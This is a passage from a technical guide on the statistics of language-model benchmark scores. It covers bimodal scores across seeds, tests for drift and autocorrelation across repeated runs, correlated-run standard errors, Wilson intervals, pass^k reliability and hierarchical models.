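This doesn't necessarily split the total score on a broad benchmark into clusters. If the questions depend on many different skills, and a seed learns each skill independently of the others, the number of skills learned follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which has one peak. Loss on ordinary training text also depends on a great many skills, and Zhao and colleagues found that its distribution across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. A split is more likely when many questions need the same skill, such as giving a valid multiple-choice answer.

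### Could the metric create the clusters?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability often result from strict metrics. Exact-match grading, for example, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token. If a model independently gets each token wrong with probability $e$, it gets a 40-token answer completely right with probability $(1-e)^{40}$.

This can split scores into two clusters even when the models themselves don't form clusters. Suppose $e$ is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1 across seeds. About 36% of the seeds would then score above 90% on exact match and 31% below 10%, with only a third in between.

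Zhao and colleagues checked for this effect using measures without a threshold. For addition, they averaged the loss on the worst token in each answer, which rises smoothly as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The seeds still formed clusters. The loss on MMLU answers was also split for the 10% mixture, and a dip test on that loss rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). For the 5% mixture, low-scoring models formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. The counting results were less clear, with the failing seeds forming a wide bump on a long tail.

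Even a continuous measure can create or hide clusters, because stretching or compressing a scale can add or remove peaks. Exact-match accuracy in the 40-token example, for instance, is a smooth function of $e$. But in these experiments the clusters appeared in both accuracy and loss, and for addition also in the lowest token probability. The Pythia results also show a physical difference between models that have a skill and models that lack it. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the metric alone produced the clusters.

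When published scores fall into two groups, "mean ± SD" describes them equally badly whether the seeds learned different skills or exact-match grading turned smooth differences between seeds into two groups.

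## Which checks should come before an error bar is reported?

A model can get worse halfway through a day of testing and still leave a set of scores that looks ordinary in a histogram. Only the order of the runs reveals the change, so the checks have to begin before the first run:

1. Write down the estimand and choose the tests.
2. Record the conditions of each run and the result on every question.
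3. Plot the scores in four ways.
4. Compare the early runs with the late ones.
5. Calculate the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each score and the one before) and the successive-difference ratio.
6. If a plot or test shows a problem, look for the cause in the records before changing the error bar.

### Twenty runs in one day

Suppose an evaluator made the ten runs from the first example, on a 200-question benchmark, every half hour from 9:00 to 13:30, and then made ten more. Unknown to the evaluator, the provider changed something just before 14:00, and the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

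| Run | Start | Score | (Score − 70.5)² | (Change from previous run)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 72 | 2.25 | – |
| 2 | 9:30 | 74 | 12.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 10:00 | 73 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 10:30 | 70 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 5 | 11:00 | 71 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6 | 11:30 | 75 | 20.25 | 16 |
| 7 | 12:00 | 72 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 8 | 12:30 | 73 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 13:00 | 69 | 2.25 | 16 |
| 10 | 13:30 | 71 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 11 | 14:00 | 68 | 6.25 | 9 |
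| 12 | 14:30 | 70 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 13 | 15:00 | 69 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 14 | 15:30 | 66 | 20.25 | 9 |
| 15 | 16:00 | 69 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 16 | 16:30 | 72 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 17 | 17:00 | 70 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 18 | 17:30 | 71 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 19 | 18:00 | 67 | 12.25 | 16 |
| 20 | 18:30 | 68 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Sum | | 1,410 | 105 | 124 |

The mean is 70.5 and the SD is √(105/19), or 2.35 points. The usual SE of 0.53 gives a 95% confidence interval from 69.4 to 71.6, which contains neither the morning's true accuracy nor the afternoon's.

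### What to record

The quantity being estimated here is the accuracy of one dated model snapshot on these 200 questions. NAAIMES recommends recording the model version, the provider, all settings and the exact version of the evaluation code, and keeping full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. Blackwell and colleagues add the date and the API, partly because users can set some APIs to switch to new model versions automatically. The version of the harness (the program that sends the questions and grades the answers) matters as much as the model's, since a new grading rule halfway through the runs would look like a change in the model.

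Each run also needs a recorded start time. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) notes that some assumptions of a regression model can be tested only after someone chooses an order for the data, and the same is true of independence between runs. If the evaluator launches 20 runs at once, the order of the result files may be unrelated to the order in which the provider handled them. The time of each request is then more useful than the run number for ordering the runs.

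Checking how many requests failed in each run, and how the harness graded them, can show whether a low score came from the model or the connection. A crashed run should stay in the list as a gap, because otherwise two runs an hour apart would count as consecutive in the calculations.

Per-question results are needed to run the dispersion test and to trace a fault to its cause. NAAIMES also suggests labelling logs by purpose, which helps keep debugging runs out of the average.

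The plots and tests below cannot detect a fault that lowers every run's score equally. NAAIMES advises checking for such a fault by comparing a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

In the example, the log shows the same snapshot name and harness version all day, and no failed requests.

### Four plots

NIST's *4-Plot* uses four graphs to test the assumptions behind a measurement. According to NIST's *Case Studies Introduction*, checks of location and variation show whether there is a constant to estimate, checks of randomness show whether SD/√n is valid, and checks of the distribution show whether the mean is the best estimate of that constant.

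The run-sequence plot shows the scores in time order. NIST's *Run-Sequence Plot* says that the plot usually makes shifts in level or spread quite evident. In the example, eight of the first ten scores are above the overall mean of 70.5, but only two of the last ten are. The spread looks about the same in both halves.

The lag plot shows each score against the one before it, so 20 runs give 19 points. NIST's *Lag Plot* explains that random data should show no identifiable structure, while a sloping band of points indicates correlation. Here the plot is hard to interpret. In ten of the 19 pairs, both scores are on the same side of the mean, about as many as chance would produce. The points slope upwards slightly, but mostly because of a few pairs far from the centre.

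The histogram has a single symmetrical peak, with counts of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 for scores from 66 to 75. The means of the two halves are only 3 points apart, or 1.6 times the SD of 1.83 within each half, which is too close to produce separate peaks. The dip test, which checks for more than one peak, wouldn't help either.

The normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. Normal data fall roughly on a straight line. The lowest score in the example is 1.91 SDs below the mean, compared with an average of 1.87 for the lowest of 20 normal values. The correlation between the scores and their expected values is 0.994, so the points fall almost exactly on a straight line.

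Neither the histogram nor the probability plot shows the drop, because neither uses the order of the runs. An evaluator who checked only for a bell shape would have published the wrong interval and been more confident in it.

### Early runs against late runs

If there is doubt, NIST (2019) advises testing whether apparent differences are significant before pooling measurements. For a series of runs, the simplest such test is a t-test comparing the first half with the second.

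The first ten runs have a mean of 72.0 and the last ten a mean of 69.0. The squared distances from each half's own mean add up to 30 in both cases. Together they give a variance of 60/18, or 3.33, and the difference between the means has an SE of

$$\sqrt{3.33\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}\right)}=0.82$$

The 3.0-point difference is 3.7 SEs. If the runs were independent and the accuracy constant, a gap this large in either direction would occur about twice in 1,000 sets of runs.

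The evaluator has to choose the dividing point in advance. Trying all 19 possible splits and reporting the most striking one would raise the false-alarm rate to several times the nominal 5%. But a fixed split is less sensitive to changes at other times. If the same drop had come after run 17, it would have affected only three of the last ten runs, and the expected difference between the halves would have been 0.9 points, or about one SE.

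NIST's case studies test for drift by fitting a straight line to the data instead. In the example, the line falls by 0.25 points per run, and the slope is 3.4 standard errors from zero. The line explains 39% of the variance and a single step at 14:00 explains 43%, which is too close to tell from the scores alone whether the model got worse suddenly or gradually.

### Lag-1 autocorrelation

The lag-1 autocorrelation multiplies each score's distance from the mean by the next score's distance, adds up the products and divides by the sum of squares:

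$$r_1=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_{i+1}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The first two runs are 1.5 and 3.5 points above the mean, so the product of their deviations is 5.25. The 19 products add up to 38.75, and $r_1$ is 38.75/105, or 0.37.

NIST tests for randomness by checking whether autocorrelations fall within a band around zero, which at the 95% level is $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$. For 20 runs the limit is 0.44, so an autocorrelation of 0.37 is not significant. The upper limit is slightly too high for short series, because the lag-1 autocorrelation of independent runs averages $-1/n$ instead of zero. Autocorrelation is calculated from each run's deviation from the sample mean, and if one run is above that mean, the others are on average slightly below it.

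### The mean successive difference test

The last test uses the ratio that von Neumann studied, which divides the sum of squared changes between neighbouring runs by the sum of squared distances from the mean:

$$M=\frac{\sum_{i=2}^{n}d_i^2}{(n-1)s^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the change from run $i-1$ to run $i$, and $s$ is the SD, so $(n-1)s^2$ is the sum of squared distances.

If the runs are independent and share one distribution, every order of the scores is equally likely, so any two scores are equally likely to be neighbours. The average squared difference between two different scores is twice the sample variance, $2s^2$. There are $n-1$ pairs of neighbours, so the numerator averages $2(n-1)s^2$. The denominator is $(n-1)s^2$ in every order, so $M$ averages exactly 2. This doesn't require a normal distribution.

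For normal scores, the variance of $M$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(M)=\frac{4(n-2)}{n^2-1}$$

With 20 runs, the variance of $M$ is 72/399, or 0.18, so its SD is 0.42. Slow drift and positive correlation lower $M$, and scores that alternate between high and low raise it. MathWorld gives the limits of $M$ as 0 and 4.

In the example, $M$ is 124/105, or 1.18, which is 1.93 SDs below 2. Independent runs would produce a value this low about 3% of the time. Neubauer's column *Testing for Randomness*, written for the standards body ASTM International, gives critical values for sample sizes from 10 to 1,000. For 20 runs, the lower limit is 1.300 at the 5% level and 1.041 at the 1% level, so the example is significant at 5% but not at 1%.

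Neubauer applies the test to 25 weekly yields from a chemical plant. The squared changes add up to 31.68 and the squared distances from the mean to 25.13, so their ratio, $M$, is 1.26. This is below the 5% limit of 1.367, and a chart of the yields shows a slow cycle.

$M$ and the lag-1 autocorrelation are nearly the same measurement. Expanding the squares in the numerator gives

$$M=2(1-r_1)-\frac{(x_1-\bar{x})^2+(x_n-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

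For the 20 runs, this is 1.26 − 0.08 = 1.18. The two tests gave different results mainly because NIST's band allows a 2.5% false-alarm rate on each side, whereas Neubauer's limit puts the full 5% on the low side. A two-sided version of his test would have a lower limit of about 1.17, and the example's value is just above that. The one-sided test is reasonable when the concern is an SE that is too small, provided the evaluator chose it beforehand. Either way, the evidence from $M$ is much weaker than that from the early–late comparison.

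Software can report a different ratio. *Von Neumann's Successive Difference Test*, by Signorell, documents an R function that multiplies $M$ by $n/(n-1)$ by default. The average for independent runs is then $2n/(n-1)$, or 2.22 for ten runs, so Neubauer's limits no longer apply directly. The function also removes missing values without warning, so it treats the runs before and after a crashed run as consecutive.

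To avoid relying on a table or a normal distribution, an evaluator can shuffle the scores several thousand times and count how often the shuffled ratio is as low as the real one. If a few extreme scores dominate the sums, the evaluator can use the version by Bartels that MathWorld describes, which replaces the scores with their ranks.

### Tracing a warning to its cause

The tests can't identify a cause, because a drop, a steady decline and a slow random fluctuation can all produce a low $M$ and a large early–late difference.

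Fitting a possible explanation and testing the residuals, the distances between the data and the fitted model, can narrow the possibilities. NIST recommends applying the four plots to these residuals. Subtracting 72 from the morning scores and 69 from the afternoon scores leaves residuals whose squared changes from one run to the next sum to 115 and whose squares sum to 60. The ratio is 1.92, close to the 2 expected without correlation, so a single drop between morning and afternoon is enough to explain the correlation.

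Results for each question can help explain the 3-point drop, which amounts to six fewer correct answers per run, or 60 over ten runs. Suppose the evaluator sorts the questions by the length of the model's morning answers. On the eight questions with the longest answers, the model was right in 76 of 80 attempts in the morning and 20 of 80 in the afternoon, which accounts for 56 of the 60 lost correct answers. In the logs, the afternoon answers to these questions all stop at the same length, so the provider probably introduced a lower limit on answer length.

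Sorting by the morning's answer lengths avoids selection bias. If the evaluator had picked the eight questions whose scores fell the most, those questions would have shown a large drop even without a fault, because some questions score lower in the afternoon by chance.

Both tests of neighbouring runs can miss some patterns. Suppose an evaluator makes two runs every morning and two every evening, and the morning scores are always higher. Half of the changes between neighbours are near zero and half are large, so $M$ is near 2 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is near 0. But scores two runs apart are almost perfectly negatively correlated. Plotting the scores against the hour of the day would show the pattern.

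### Ten runs, or three

With ten runs, the lag-1 autocorrelation must exceed 0.62 in absolute value to fall outside NIST's band, and $M$ must be below 1.062 to reach Neubauer's 5% limit. Correlations strong enough to make an error bar misleading often don't produce values this extreme. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring runs and halves with each further step. With ten runs, the usual SE is then typically too small by a factor of 1.8. By an approximate calculation, the test based on $M$ would detect this correlation about 40% of the time with ten runs and about two-thirds of the time with 20.

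A drop halfway through is easier to detect. If accuracy falls by 3 points and the noise has an SD of 1.83, the early–late comparison detects the drop about 60% of the time with 10 runs and more than 90% with 20.

With three to five runs, passing a test means almost nothing. Three different scores can occur in six orders, and the two that rise or fall steadily give the lowest value of $M$. One of those two occurs by chance a third of the time, so no order of three scores can fail the test at the 5% level. With four scores, a steady rise or fall has a probability of 2 in 24, or 8%, which is still too high. With five, the probability drops below 5%, to 2 in 120.

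The lag-1 band is even less useful for small sets. The highest possible $r_1$ is $\cos(2\pi/(n+1))$, which is 0 for three runs and 0.5 for five, while the band extends to 1.13 and 0.88. With fewer than eight runs, positive autocorrelation can't fall outside the band, however strong it is. The early–late comparison isn't much better. With two early and two late runs and the same noise, their means would typically have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be detected.

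Benchmarks are commonly run three times. Blackwell and colleagues found that, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, more than three repeats were rarely needed to get a prediction interval no wider than 1 point. Stopping at three saves money when the runs are independent, but three runs are too few to show whether they are.

With so few runs, the evaluator has to rely on experimental design, spreading the runs over different days and hours and, when comparing two models, interleaving their runs in random order. A cheap monitor, such as the hourly one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues used, can also provide far more evidence about an endpoint's stability than three benchmark scores.

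### False alarms and the case against testing first

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 14% of sound data sets, and five would do so in 23%. The real figures are somewhat lower here because $M$ and $r_1$ overlap heavily. A full autocorrelation plot adds many more comparisons, and NIST notes that about one lag in 20 will be significant by chance.

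One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With three tests, each has a threshold of 1.7%. The early–late comparison in the example, at 0.2%, still passes, but the 3% result for $M$ doesn't.

Some statisticians object to any preliminary testing of assumptions. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) argues that the whole procedure should be judged by how well it performs, including the preliminary test, and reports that surprisingly many authors who have studied this advise against such tests. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Hennig describes a "goodness-of-fit paradox" in which keeping only the data sets that pass a test usually means that the assumed model no longer holds exactly for them. Mayo replies that this does no harm if the test is independent of the main question, but Hennig says that most tests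 don't meet this condition precisely.

The paradox is a minor concern for benchmark runs. If the scores are independent and normal, $M$, $r_1$ and the early–late comparison are statistically independent of the mean and the SD, so a 95% interval still covers the true mean 95% of the time among the sets that pass the checks. This should be approximately true for scores that are only roughly normal.

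The more serious danger is that bad sets also pass, as most of the correlated ten-run sets would. Discarding failed sets and rerunning until one passes makes this worse, because readers never learn how often the service had problems. The failed sets belong in the published results.

### A frozen model on a local machine

Most of these checks are unnecessary if each run's score depends only on its random seed and the seeds are independent random draws. The scores are then independent and share one distribution, so any warning from a test of run order would be a false alarm. A score depends only on the seed when the model's weights are in a file on the evaluator's own machine, nothing else runs there, the software adds numbers in the same order every time, and each run starts from a clean state.

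The evaluator can therefore skip the run-sequence and lag plots, the early–late comparison and both tests of neighbouring runs. The evaluator can also skip the histogram and probability plot if the benchmark grades each answer right or wrong, weights every question equally and asks each question separately, because the run scores must then have a single peak. Both plots remain useful for tasks with partial credit.

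One extra run can replace all of the dropped checks. After the last run, the evaluator repeats the first run with the same seed and compares the answers word for word. If they are identical, the weights, software and settings very probably stayed the same throughout. This comparison is far more sensitive than any test on 20 scores because it can reveal a change too small to alter the score. Blackwell and colleagues' local model would have passed it.

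The records are still necessary. A list of seeds shows whether two runs accidentally used the same seed, which the plots and the repeated run would not reliably show. Any claim about new questions also requires per-question results.

The exemption also applies only if no other jobs share the machine, because they may change the batch sizes and therefore the answers. Agent tasks with time limits aren't exempt either, because a processor that slows down as it heats up can make later runs fail more often even though the model hasn't changed. In both cases the evaluator should keep the run-sequence plot and the early–late comparison, which take only seconds once the scores and start times are recorded.

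## What should be reported when a check fails?

Widening the error bar is the right response to only some failures. A wider bar can account for correlation between runs, but if the model changed halfway through, the bar is still centred on an accuracy the model may never have had.

### Correlated runs with a steady mean

If the runs share one mean but neighbouring scores resemble each other, an evaluator can estimate the standard error from the series itself. The simplest method, batch means, divides the runs in time order into $a$ blocks of equal length and treats the block averages as the data. Averages of long blocks are nearly independent even when single runs are not. *On the use of marginal posteriors in marginal likelihood estimation via importance-sampling* (2013) gives the formula as

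$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{a(a-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{a}(\bar{y}_j-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_j$ is the average of block $j$ and $\bar{y}$ the overall mean. This is the usual SE with blocks in place of runs.

Suppose 12 runs score 70, 71, 72, 74, 75, 73, 72, 73, 71, 70, 72 and 71. Their mean is 72 and the usual SE is 0.44. Blocks of three consecutive runs average 71, 74, 72 and 71. The squared differences between these averages and 72 sum to 6, so the SE from the four blocks is $\sqrt{6/(4 \times 3)}$, or 0.71. The Student's t multiplier for four blocks is 3.18, so the 95% interval extends 2.25 points either side of the mean, compared with 0.98 using the usual SE.

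The Newey–West method, which comes from econometrics, keeps the single runs and adds the products of nearby deviations. If $e_i$ is the distance of run $i$ from the mean,

$$SE^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}e_ie_{i+k}\right]$$

The evaluator chooses $L$, the number of steps over which runs may be correlated. The weights shrink with distance, which keeps the estimated variance from being negative. In the example, the squares add up to 26, the products of neighbouring runs to 12 and the products of runs two apart to 1. With $L=2$ the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the bracket is 26 + 2 × (8 + 1/3) = 42.7. Dividing by 144 and taking the square root gives an SE of 0.54.

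According to *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (2018), this method is equivalent, for long series, to batch means with overlapping blocks of $L+1$ runs. MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a simulation method in which each draw depends on the one before, so its users also have to deal with correlated results. The gap between 0.71 and 0.54 shows that 12 runs are too few to estimate their correlation well. *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator* (2019) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from $a$ blocks as about $\sqrt{2/a}$, which is 71% for four blocks and 20% for 50.

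Both methods also underestimate the SE when the series is short. In the earlier example of 20 runs, where the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each step, the true SE is 0.75. Typical estimates are 0.43 from the usual formula, 0.54 from Newey–West with $L=3$, and 0.61 from five blocks of four runs. With 200 runs, the true SE is 0.24. Blocks of eight and Newey–West with $L=7$ both give about 0.22, while the usual formula gives 0.14.

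Those block lengths follow the rule in *Batch size selection* that the best length grows with the cube root of the number of runs. Keeping the number of blocks fixed as the series grows is a mistake because, as *Fixed-width output analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* notes, the estimate then never converges to the true variance. Few evaluators can afford 200 runs of a benchmark. With ten or fewer, it is better to leave more time between runs, so that the correlation fades, than to correct for it afterwards.

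### A level that moved

Neither method helps when the mean changes. In the 20-run example from the previous section, the afternoon's long answers all stopped at the same length, which gave the evaluator a reason to split the series at 14:00. The report should then give two scores, 72.0 ± 1.3 for 9:00 to 13:30 and 69.0 ± 1.3 for 14:00 to 18:30, along with the probable cause. Each interval is slightly wider than the pooled one of ±1.1 because it uses only ten runs. As in the early–late comparison, the evaluator should not use the scores to choose where to split the series.

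When the score level drifts gradually, there is no correct point at which to split the runs. Dating each score at least lets readers identify which version of the service it describes, but anyone who wants the current level has to run the benchmark again.

Someone who wants the average over a period, such as a month of a provider's service, can draw the run times at random from that period. Each score is then an independent draw from the same mixture of good and bad moments, so the usual SE is valid for the period's average even though the level changes. The estimate is less precise than one from evenly spaced runs, however. In the earlier example of a steady climb from 70 to 74 percent, the true SE is 0.34 points for 20 runs at random times and 0.22 for 20 evenly spaced runs.

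### Comparing two models while the service changes

An evaluator comparing two models can often cancel the drift instead of measuring it. Suppose model B is truly 1 point better than model A, but the shared service gets worse by 0.2 points with each run. The evaluator runs each model ten times.

| Order of the 20 runs | Average position of A | Average position of B | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
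| All of A, then all of B | 5.5 | 15.5 | A ahead by 1.0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 10 | 11 | B ahead by 0.8 |
| A, B, B, A, … | 10.5 | 10.5 | B ahead by 1.0 |

Finishing all of one model's runs before starting the other's gives the wrong winner. If the drift continued, 20 runs of each would make the error worse, because the two models' average positions in the run order would be 20 places apart instead of 10. With 10 runs of each, alternating the models removes nine tenths of the bias, and running them in the order A, B, B, A removes all of it when the drift is a straight line.

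The SE should be calculated from the differences within neighbouring pairs. If single runs have a noise SD of 1.5 points, each difference has an SD of about 2.1, and ten pairs give an SE of 0.67. Treating the scores as two unrelated groups would give an SE of 0.87, because the drift inflates both groups' SDs.

A fixed run order can coincide with a pattern in the service. If every second request went to a slower server, strict alternation would send all of one model's runs there. Tossing a coin to decide which model goes first in each pair prevents this, though it adds a little noise. Pairing also works only for changes that affect both models equally. Two models from different providers have separate faults, which don't cancel, and even a perfectly paired comparison doesn't measure either model's absolute score.

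### Scores in separate groups

When scores fall into two groups, the evaluator should report the share of runs in each group and the group's typical score. For example, if 16 of 20 runs average 60 and the other four average 20, with an SD of 1 in each group, readers learn far more from those figures than from "52 ± 16". However, they can't use them to rank models as they could with a single number.

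The groups are best defined by a cause, such as whether the grading program could read the answers. If the evaluator picks a dividing line after seeing the scores, even single-peaked data will produce two neat groups. When the cause is unknown, the evaluator can report quantiles, which don't require a dividing line. In this example, the 10th percentile is about 20 and the median is about 60.

With few runs, printing every score is better than any summary. The three seeds of the Greek-language model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Listing these scores takes half a line and lets readers see that one is well below the other two. "Mean 73.8, SD 4.4" takes almost as much room and hides the low score.

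### Tasks that have to succeed every time

A mean score is also a poor guide for someone who needs a task to succeed on every attempt. The relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed. If a model was right in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. A model that was right five times out of six has a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and on average that shortcut overestimates reliability.

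In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

| Average of the top five models | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one question | 96.9% |
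| Four correct out of four attempts at one question | 95.5% |
| Four correct out of four attempts at all four questions in a family | 85.8% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt, so the drop to 86% is large. Most of the drop comes from requiring success on all four variants, since repeating the same question lowers the average by only 1.4 points. A family fails if any of its questions does, so a failure rate of 4.5% per question becomes 14% per family.

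The mean score alone is not enough to calculate the 86%. If all answers were independent and had a 96.9% chance of being right, 16 correct answers in a row would occur only 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures are concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts.

Reliability is harder to measure precisely than accuracy. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% interval is ±1.5 points for a single attempt but ±4.3 for a whole family. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability on everyday requests. Attempts made in a single session measure reliability only under that session's conditions. If a provider returned stored answers, the measured pass^k would be too high.

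### Small benchmarks and the central limit theorem

The simple interval of 1.96 SEs either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova) argues that many benchmarks are too small for it. For example, a model that gets all 20 questions right has an SE of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though it could still get the next question wrong.

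They tested the simple interval on simulated benchmark results, where the true accuracy was known. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

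One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. The simple formula calculates the SE from the observed accuracy. Wilson's method instead asks which true accuracies would make the observed one unsurprising, and uses the SE that belongs to each. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$\frac{c+\frac{z^2}{2}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{c(N-c)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4}}}{N+z^2}$$

for $c$ correct answers to $N$ questions, with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval.

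| Correct answers | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 144 of 200 | 65.8% to 78.2% | 65.4% to 77.8% |

The formula works for any proportion of independent trials. For the four low runs out of 20 above, it puts the long-run share of low runs between 8% and 42%.

The other alternative is a Bayesian interval. The method first assumes that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates on the results, which gives 83.9% to 99.9% for 20 correct answers out of 20. Its coverage was nearly perfect in the main simulation, but that simulation favored it by drawing accuracies from the same uniform distribution the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, though less so as the number of questions grew.

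Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. The last row of the table supports using it even with 200, where the two intervals differ by less than half a point. They still prefer the alternatives, because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough and the alternatives are just as easy to use. Their largest simulated benchmark had 100 questions, so the "few hundred" in the paper's full title is a judgement rather than a measured threshold.

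Later simulations also support using the Wilson interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared methods on synthetic data that included extreme cases and on samples from real benchmark results, and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 questions. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the simple interval's coverage is consistently below 95%, and is especially low when there are few questions and accuracy is high. The Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the target, but it also falls in those conditions, to 89% with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%.

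For a single right-or-wrong score, the dispute is easy to settle because the Wilson interval takes no extra effort and matches the simple interval on large benchmarks. Comparisons between models are less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for two models that answer the same questions, but in Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's adjusted simple formula had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions.

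Formulas that assume independent answers can't correct for dependence between them. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) computed Wilson intervals for repeated trials that shared a prompt, then resampled whole groups of trials, which gave intervals that were typically 4.1 times as wide. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation of small benchmarks with related questions, even clustered standard errors gave poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the question groups came close to 95%.

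A small number of runs causes a similar problem, but using Student's t distribution solves it if the run scores are independent and roughly normal. With three runs, an interval of 1.96 SEs on either side of the sample mean would contain the true mean only 81% of the time. The correct factor for 95% coverage is 4.30, which extends the interval to about 2.5 SDs on either side.

### A range for the next run

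Readers who plan to rerun a benchmark need a prediction interval, which accounts for both the noise in the next run and the error in the published mean.

For the ten runs at the start, the 95% prediction interval for the next run extends 4.3 points either side of the mean. With three runs and the same SD, it would extend 9.1 points. More runs make the interval narrower, but its half-width can't fall below 1.96 SDs, or 3.6 points here, because they can't reduce the noise in the next run.

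More questions do reduce that noise. Blackwell and colleagues compared a benchmark of 100 questions with one of 5,760. At default settings, every model needed fewer repeats on the larger benchmark to get a prediction interval narrower than 1 percentage point. Their intervals are for the mean score of another equally large set of runs, which varies less than the score of a single run.

If the scores are lopsided or fall into groups, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest scores instead of a range based on the standard deviation. When every order of the runs is equally likely, the next score has at least a $(n-1)/(n+1)$ probability of falling between these two, whatever the shape of the distribution. This bound is about 82% for ten runs and reaches 95% at 39 runs. Neither range holds if the provider changes the model before the next run.

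### Estimating questions, runs and days together

Correcting for each source of variation separately becomes awkward when several are present. A hierarchical model estimates them together. For right-or-wrong answers, it can take the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+q_i+u_r+v_d$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer to question $i$ in run $r$ on day $d$. The left side is the log-odds, a scale without upper or lower limits. The terms $q_i$, $u_r$ and $v_d$ are the effects of the question, the run and the day. The model treats each kind of effect as a set of draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates how widely each kind varies.

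The model also pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall mean, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose true daily levels have an SD of 1 point, single runs vary around those levels with an SD of 1.5, and two runs on Tuesday average 3 points below the rest. The noise variance of Tuesday's average is 1.5²/2, or 1.125, so the model weights the observed drop by 1/(1 + 1.125), or 0.47, and estimates a real drop of 1.4 points. With nine runs on Tuesday, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 2.4 points.

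*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models. One purpose of the software is to analyse evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. It can also compare runs made at different times. However, the evaluator has to choose starting assumptions for every parameter and check that the calculation has converged, whereas a t-test takes one line of code.

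NIST fitted hierarchical models to its results for 22 language models and got narrower intervals for accuracy on new questions than simple averages gave. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions that the evaluator can only partly check. The hierarchical models also showed differences that don't appear in mean scores. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent across repeated attempts, but their accuracy varied more from problem to problem.

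Other recent work extends the approach. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive error bars for pass@k and pass^k that separate chance in single attempts from differences between tasks. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, let the model find groups of similar prompts, which reduced its average error by 4% to 73%. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning on an agent benchmark were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. Stability alone doesn't make an estimate accurate, because partial pooling would also stabilize a wrong estimate.

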